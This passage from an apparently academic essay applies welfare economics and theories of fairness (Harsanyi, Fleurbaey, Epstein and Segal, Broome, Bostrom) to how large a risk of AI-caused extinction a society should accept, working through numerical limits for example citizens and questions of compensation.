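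*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives a theoretical argument for the aversion. It argues that because sensible people are risk-averse, which is why they buy insurance, N deaths must be at least N times as bad for society as one. I don't think this follows. Losing a second thousand dollars hurts a person more than losing the first because they are already poorer. But someone else's death doesn't make a second person's death any worse for that second person. It may make it worse for the survivors, but extinction leaves no survivors.

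Rheinberger and Treich describe a simpler way to be more cautious, which is to place a higher value on each life lost in a catastrophe. The judge Richard Posner did this in 2004 when he estimated the cost of extinction. To reflect the horror of everyone dying, he valued each life at $28 million, about 3.5 times the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency used at the time of Rheinberger and Treich's review. For a population of 12 billion, the total came to $336 quadrillion. If a planner made each death in a catastrophe count 3.5 times as much as usual, our citizens' limit would fall from 4.9% to 1.4%. But citizens who feel this horror will already have set lower limits for themselves, so the planner would be counting it twice.

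### An evolutionary argument

Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept an equal risk of extinction, because people can have children. They cite the economists Robson and Samuelson, who argued in 2010 that evolution should favour greater aversion to shared risks than to separate risks of the same size.

Suppose that each member of a species has a 10% risk of dying before reproducing, and that each survivor has two children. If the deaths are independent, each generation is about 1.8 times as large as the one before. If there is instead a 10% chance that everyone in a generation dies together, expected growth is the same, but the species has only a 35% chance of lasting ten generations and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. The surviving species would mostly be those that avoided shared risks.

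*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a related formula for welfare. When we add up the utility of everyone who will ever live, the weight on the future falls each year by roughly the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. Births can make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction, because no one is born after it.

This may explain why people find extinction so frightening, but it doesn't justify a stricter limit on risk for people who care only about their own lives. Whether the dead can be replaced matters to people who care about future generations, and a government can count that concern, or those generations themselves, directly. If it does, it needs another reason to add an aversion to shared risk.

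Growiec and Prettner respond that any systematic extra weight on extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and they already test several rates. A higher rate can represent that weight when the danger is spread over many years. But if an AI might kill everyone at once, a higher rate can make society accept more risk, because Jones's limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that brings only wealth rises with the discount rate. At γ = 2, raising the total rate from 2% to 3% raises the limit from 4.9% to 5.5%. To represent a special dread of extinction, a planner would have to give the catastrophe itself more weight.

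### Equal risks and shared fates

Avoiding large shared losses can also conflict with fairness. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that when people's risks are independent, preferring equal risks leads to preferring more catastrophic risks. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. If each instead has an independent 50% risk, one still dies on average, but there is a 25% chance that both die.

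In one study that Rheinberger and Treich review, 53 participants chose how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, but the number of deaths would vary very slightly more with equal doses. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich class this as accepting catastrophe, but it seems to show a preference for fairness, since the participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views on which option was fairer.

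Keeney's conflict depends on people's risks being independent. A lottery that kills exactly one person in ten avoids it, because everyone faces the same risk and the number of deaths is fixed. The conflict takes another form if AI would kill either everyone or no one. People then have equal risks and equal fates. To replace that shared risk with a fixed number of deaths, society would have to let some people die while the rest enjoyed the benefits.

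In 2010 the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a criterion that puts equality of outcomes first. In the formula Al-Najjar and Pomatto give for it, the planner finds, for each outcome, the level of utility that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, giving priority to the worse off. The planner then takes the expected value of that level. If the square root is used to give priority, the level for each outcome is found by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result.

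If everyone has the same utility in an outcome, squaring undoes the square root, and the level equals that utility. So when identical people share the same fate, Fleurbaey's planner ranks gambles as they do, and the limit for our citizens is 4.9%. This seems right to me, because no one is worse off than anyone else, so there is nobody to give priority to.

If the AI were instead certain to kill some people and enrich the others, Fleurbaey's planner would accept the deaths of at most 2.5% of the population, although each citizen would accept a 4.9% risk of dying. The criterion therefore also violates ex ante Pareto, but only when people's fates differ. The table compares the limits for our identical citizens under five rules, using the square root for any rule that needs a curve.

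| Rule | An AI that might kill everyone | An AI certain to kill some people by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Priority ex ante | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Priority ex post | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Al-Najjar and Pomatto | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Fleurbaey | 4.9% | 2.5% |

Fleurbaey's rule implies the opposite of the intuition we started with. His planner considers the certain death of 10% of people as bad as a 19% chance that everyone dies, because equality makes a shared fate less bad.

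Al-Najjar and Pomatto see this as a conflict between two goals, not a flaw in the criterion. A society can reduce its shared risk by letting people's fates differ, but this increases inequality afterwards. They suggest that a planner could pursue both goals by applying a second curve to Fleurbaey's level. If that curve is the square root, it cancels the squaring, and the result is ex post priority. If it is the fourth root, the limits are 1.2% for the risk to everyone and 2.5% for the certain deaths. Al-Najjar and Pomatto don't know which axioms would justify such a rule.

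When people have different limits, Fleurbaey's rule still gives a moderate limit for the AI gamble. For Ana and Ben, if death has a value of zero, that limit is 12.7%, the same as under ex ante priority. Ex post priority gives 6.5%.

### Why priority to the worse off can favour deployment

Giving priority to the worse off shortens the wait for superintelligence in Bostrom's analysis, but it made the planner with ex post priority more cautious than any member of society. The 80-year-old and the 20-year-old from the first section show how the same concern can lead to both conclusions. Both had 20 more years to gain, but the 80-year-old had eight years left and a limit of 71%, while the 20-year-old had 60 years left and a limit of 25%.

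| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Add up years of life | 37% |
| Square root of each person's expected years (ex ante) | 45% |
| Square root of each person's years in each outcome (ex post) | 26% |

Bostrom compares people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. By that measure the 80-year-old, who has the higher limit, is worse off, so giving them more weight raises the social limit. Ex post priority has this effect too, but it also compares outcomes. In a catastrophe both people have no years left, which is worse than either person's position today, so the planner gives extra weight to avoiding it. In this example the second effect is stronger. Fleurbaey's rule keeps only the first effect, and it also gives 45%.

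The second effect doesn't always outweigh the first. Suppose one person has a year left and would live for 36 years if the AI went well, and another has 81 years left and would gain nothing. Adding up years gives a limit of 30%, and ex post priority gives 33%.

The curvature that Bostrom applies to years of life is similar to the second effect, and it generally lengthens the best wait. He treats this curvature as part of what people want for themselves, and priority as a separate matter of weighing one person against another. A planner who also applied priority to outcomes would lengthen the wait further, so Bostrom's conclusion that priority shortens the wait depends on applying it only between people.

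The limit also depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers several measures based on length of life but gives no formula for the weights. As an illustration, we can weight the 80-year-old's and the 20-year-old's years by one over the square root of each measure. Weighting by years left raises the limit from the unweighted 37% to 48%, which favours deployment. Weighting by years already lived makes the 20-year-old the worse-off person and lowers the limit to 32%. Weighting by total lifespan hardly changes the limit, because the 80-year-old would live to 88 and the 20-year-old to 80.

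Bostrom rejects the measure based on years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He prefers total lifespan as the measure, and thinks that in rich countries it still favours an earlier launch, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. He finds the effect harder to predict in poor countries, partly because many children there die young.

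Poverty shifts the acceptable probability of catastrophe in the same direction as old age. Bostrom notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations, because the difference in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

The measure that most favours waiting is what Bostrom calls the "full cup", the view that life beyond about 70 adds little. On this view a longer life is worth nothing to the two people in our example, because both can already expect to pass 70. Only the 20-year-old has anything to lose, so the limit is zero unless the AI also makes life better before 70. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study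 he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

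## Fair chances and the objection to social expected utility

When there was only one dose of a life-saving drug, the square-root society preferred tossing a coin to giving the dose outright to Ana or Ben. Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem, centers on a choice like this. If the two people count equally, Harsanyi's sum is 100 either way, so his society is indifferent to the toss. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both of them a chance.

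That preference breaks the independence axiom. Society is indifferent between giving the dose to Ana and giving it to Ben. Mixing each option half and half with giving it to Ben turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second unchanged. Independence requires society to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but Diamond's society prefers the toss. Ana and Ben each still follow expected utility, since both value the toss at 50, halfway between getting the dose and not getting it.

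Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a society should meet the same standards of rationality as a person. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is a reason to doubt that those standards include independence. Mongin and Pivato add that giving up independence is not enough to allow a preference for the toss. If society treats Ana and Ben alike, both results of the toss are as good as giving the dose to Ana, so statewise dominance also requires indifference between the toss and giving her the dose.

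### Writing fairness into the outcomes

Broome replies that the example describes the outcomes badly. "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the dose because an official picked her" are different outcomes, since Ben suffers an unfairness in the second. If that unfairness lowers his utility by 10, giving Ana the dose without a toss is worth 100 − 10 = 90 in total and the toss is worth 100. Society can then prefer the toss and keep the independence axiom, because the toss is no longer a mixture of simply giving the dose to Ana and simply giving it to Ben. *Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni 1996) builds procedural fairness into the definition of a social state in this way and shows that a sum like Harsanyi's then avoids Diamond's criticism.

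Without limits on splitting outcomes, anyone could make any inconsistent set of preferences consistent. Broome concludes that rationality must limit which differences between outcomes may matter to a person. He also draws a stronger conclusion, that we can't accept every coherent set of preferences as rational, which Mamou (2018) disputes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

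If Ben resents being passed over, the 10 belongs in his utility. If he cares only about getting the drug, a government that subtracts 10 anyway violates Pareto indifference, as the government that valued cathedrals did. Harsanyi's theorem also requires society to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one in which "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" is certain. That lottery is impossible because a toss that Ana is certain to win isn't fair.

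### A quadratic function

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep the simple outcomes and drop independence for society. They assume that individuals follow expected utility and that society satisfies continuity and the strong Pareto rule, and they add two axioms:

- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between two options, and some people prefer the first while others prefer the second, society prefers an even toss between them to either one.
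- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between a 70–30 mixture of them and a 30–70 mixture, and likewise for any other odds.

Society's welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One version for two people is

W = θ(U_A² + U_B²) + 2U_A U_B

where θ is at least 0 and less than 1. At θ = 1 the formula would be the square of the sum and would give Harsanyi's ranking. The lower θ is, the more society cares about equal prospects. The last column of the table shows what society would pay for fairness, as the highest chance of losing the dose altogether that it would accept in order to hold a toss.

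| θ | Give Ana the dose | Toss a coin | Acceptable chance of losing the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Harsanyi) | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 9,500 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 18.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | anything short of certainty |

The square-root society also prefers the toss but violates mixture symmetry. It finds (100, 0) and (25, 25) equally good, yet it scores a mixture of three quarters the first and one quarter the second at 11.5, and the mixture with those proportions reversed at 10.9.

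The quadratic function doesn't always favor the fairer option. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argued that when we can save either five people or one, a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. With θ = 0.5, the six-person version of the formula gives 225,000 for saving the five and 82,500 for the toss, and saving the five scores higher for every permitted θ.

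Unlike Harsanyi's sum, the quadratic function requires society to know how well off Ana and Ben are, as well as how much each would gain. Adding 50 to all of Ana's utilities can change a quadratic society's choices, but it doesn't change how the sum ranks the options.

### Tossing again

Suppose Ana wins the toss. A government that prefers a toss to giving her the dose seems to have the same reason to toss again, and it would go on tossing forever.

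Epstein and Segal reply that Ana and Ben no longer have equal claims, because Ben has had his chance, and that society should judge what to do now as part of the whole plan. If society accepts the result when Ben wins but tosses again when Ana wins, Ben's chance of the dose is 75% and Ana's is 25%. With θ = 0.5, that plan is worth 6,875, less than the 7,500 for a single toss.

In another of their examples, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, the first unit of money adds 2 and the second adds 1, and society multiplies the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 before the toss. Once the first person has won the health, a society that recalculates from scratch will compare 12 × 2 with 10 × 3 and give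 all the money to the loser. If both people expect this, each has an expected utility of only 6.5 before the toss. To keep to the better plan, society must take account of the loser's earlier chance of winning the health, which makes its present choice depend on something that could have happened but didn't.

Harsanyi had another argument against official lotteries. Accidents of birth and life already distribute luck at random, and he asked why a lottery run by bureaucrats should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal accept that one lottery may be enough. If someone's kidneys fail, society could draw lots to choose a healthy person who must swap kidneys with the patient. If the swap itself had no downside, a utilitarian society would be indifferent to holding this second lottery. The society Epstein and Segal describe would oppose it because the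 natural lottery has already taken place.

However, their model doesn't specify when society should start counting a person's chances. Someone born in a poor country may have had their fair chance at conception, or may never have had one. Society has to decide which before it can say whether they have a claim to a share of what AI produces.

### Separating the lottery of birth from the coin

Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, has a 50% chance of getting the dose whether the government gives it to Ana or tosses a coin. In the first case all the uncertainty is about who the observer is, and in the second it is about what will happen. Under the 2010 proposal by Grant and colleagues, the observer may prefer uncertainty about what will happen. Mongin and Pivato explain that the function society applies to each person's expected utility is then concave,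 so it flattens as it rises.

The function can differ from person to person, so this observer, unlike Harsanyi's, can think Ana and Ben equally well off in every outcome and still defer to both their limits. One way is to leave Ben's utilities alone and raise Ana's, as fractions of 100, to the power 0.23, so that her 80 for present life counts as 95, the same as his. Each of them still ranks gambles as before, and the social limit is about 8%. (This is an illustration and does not come from their paper.)

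If people do not follow expected utility, the sum of their own valuations can also be higher for the toss, because each may value a 50% chance of the dose at more than half the dose's value. But for cautious people with the risk function r(q) = q², a 50% chance of a dose worth 100 is worth only 25. The toss then totals 50, compared with 100 for giving the dose to one of them outright.

### Who gets the gains from AI

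In the AI gamble, everyone has the same chance of dying, and either everyone dies or no one does. Broome holds that fairness concerns how equally people's claims are met, not how well. As quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he writes that people can be treated with perfect fairness even if they get "none at all" of what they have a claim to. In this sense extinction is perfectly fair, so we have to object to it on other grounds.

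Rules that value fair chances therefore barely change the limit for Ana and Ben. It is 12.5% under Harsanyi's sum, 12.6% under the quadratic function with θ = 0.5, and 12.8% with θ = 0. It rises because deploying the AI makes their prospects equal, while refusing it leaves Ana at 80 and Ben at 95.

Fairness matters more when some people get most of the gains. Suppose a shareholder in an AI company and their neighbour both have lives now worth 80, and success would raise the shareholder's to 120 and leave the neighbour's at 80. The government could allocate the gains by lottery or divide them.

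| After success | Shareholder's limit | Neighbour's limit | Harsanyi's sum | Quadratic (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder gets everything | 33.3% | 0% | 20% | 19.5% |
| They toss a coin for the gains | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| They share the gains equally | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the neighbour would risk death for no benefit, and Harsanyi's sum does not take this into account. The quadratic function lowers the limit by only half a percentage point. Under either the lottery or the sharing rule, the AI is acceptable to both people at any risk up to 20%.

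Sharing is better than a lottery where it is possible. Epstein and Segal point out that a lottery adds nothing when society can divide a good and people have diminishing use for more of it. Lotteries also leave people unequal afterwards. Mongin and Pivato give an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which society chooses between a certain 3 for one person and 1 for another, and a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other nothing. The toss gives them equal prospects, but the certain option always leaves them less unequal. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the certain option, writing that policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". A lottery still makes sense for things that can't be divided, such as the first places in a trial of a treatment that slows ageing. It also makes it harder for officials to favour their friends.

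### People exposed above their own limit

With equal weights, society deploys at a 10% risk. Ana's expected utility rises from 80 to 90 and Ben's falls from 95 to 90. Ben must run twice the highest risk he would accept, and no rule that favors equal prospects will support his objection, because deploying the AI makes his prospects equal to Ana's.

Other accounts of fairness don't help Ben either. In *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense of Others*, Rowe (2019) describes the Competing Claims View, on which a person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are compared with others. Ana has the stronger claim because she stands to gain 10 and is worse off, while Ben stands to lose 5. Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that fairness doesn't apply directly to risks. If only outcomes count, Ben has no complaint of unfairness after success,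 when he is better off than before, or after a catastrophe, when everyone is dead.

Ben objects that other people have decided to risk his life on terms he would refuse. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that the losers from a social risk are owed a reason to accept it. Normally a government can give that reason after the event, to people who have to live with the result. If the risk is extinction, the government can only give the reason beforehand and must give it to everyone, since nobody knows whether they will be a loser.

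A lottery over the decision itself doesn't remove the complaint. If the government tosses a coin to decide whether to deploy, Ben's expected utility is 92.5, which is still less than 95. (At risks between 12.5% and 12.7%, the quadratic society with θ = 0.5 would actually prefer such a lottery to either deploying or refusing. It is hard to imagine a government defending that to its citizens.)

A government could instead give extra weight to people it makes worse off. If it counts each person's expected loss twice, the limit for Ana and Ben falls from 12.5% to 10%, and if it counts losses ten times, the limit falls to 6.4%. But this depends on what the government treats as the starting point. If the AI is already running and the government is deciding whether to switch it off, Ana would lose from switching it off at a 10% risk, and counting losses twice raises the limit to 15%.

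Compensation does better. At a 10% risk, Ben would accept the AI if success were worth 105.6 to him instead of 100, and Ana would still accept it if success were worth only 88.9 to her. If Ana can transfer utility to Ben without loss, she can therefore give him more than he needs. She can compensate him for any risk up to 12.5%, which is also the limit under equal weights. If a government deploys the AI at a risk between 5% and 12.5% without arranging this transfer, Ben has a complaint that the government could have answered.

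Money can't always do this, as Jones's example of a citizen with γ = 3 showed, but longer life works much better. By Jones's formula, this citizen would accept a 10% risk from an AI that brings 10% growth if it also cut their yearly chance of dying from 1% to about 0.84%. So cautious people may value a guaranteed share in the medical benefits far more than a share in the profits, if they can trust the guarantee.

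All of this compensation arrives only if the AI goes well. After an ordinary industrial disaster, a court can make the company pay the survivors and the families of the dead, and the prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to be careful. After extinction there would be no court, company or heirs. Only payments made before the launch reach people in every outcome, and they can't make up for much. By Jones's formula, a citizen with γ = 2 facing a 10% risk loses 17.5 units of lifetime utility, even if success brings 10% growth. A year of unlimited consumption before the launch would give back at most 1 unit.
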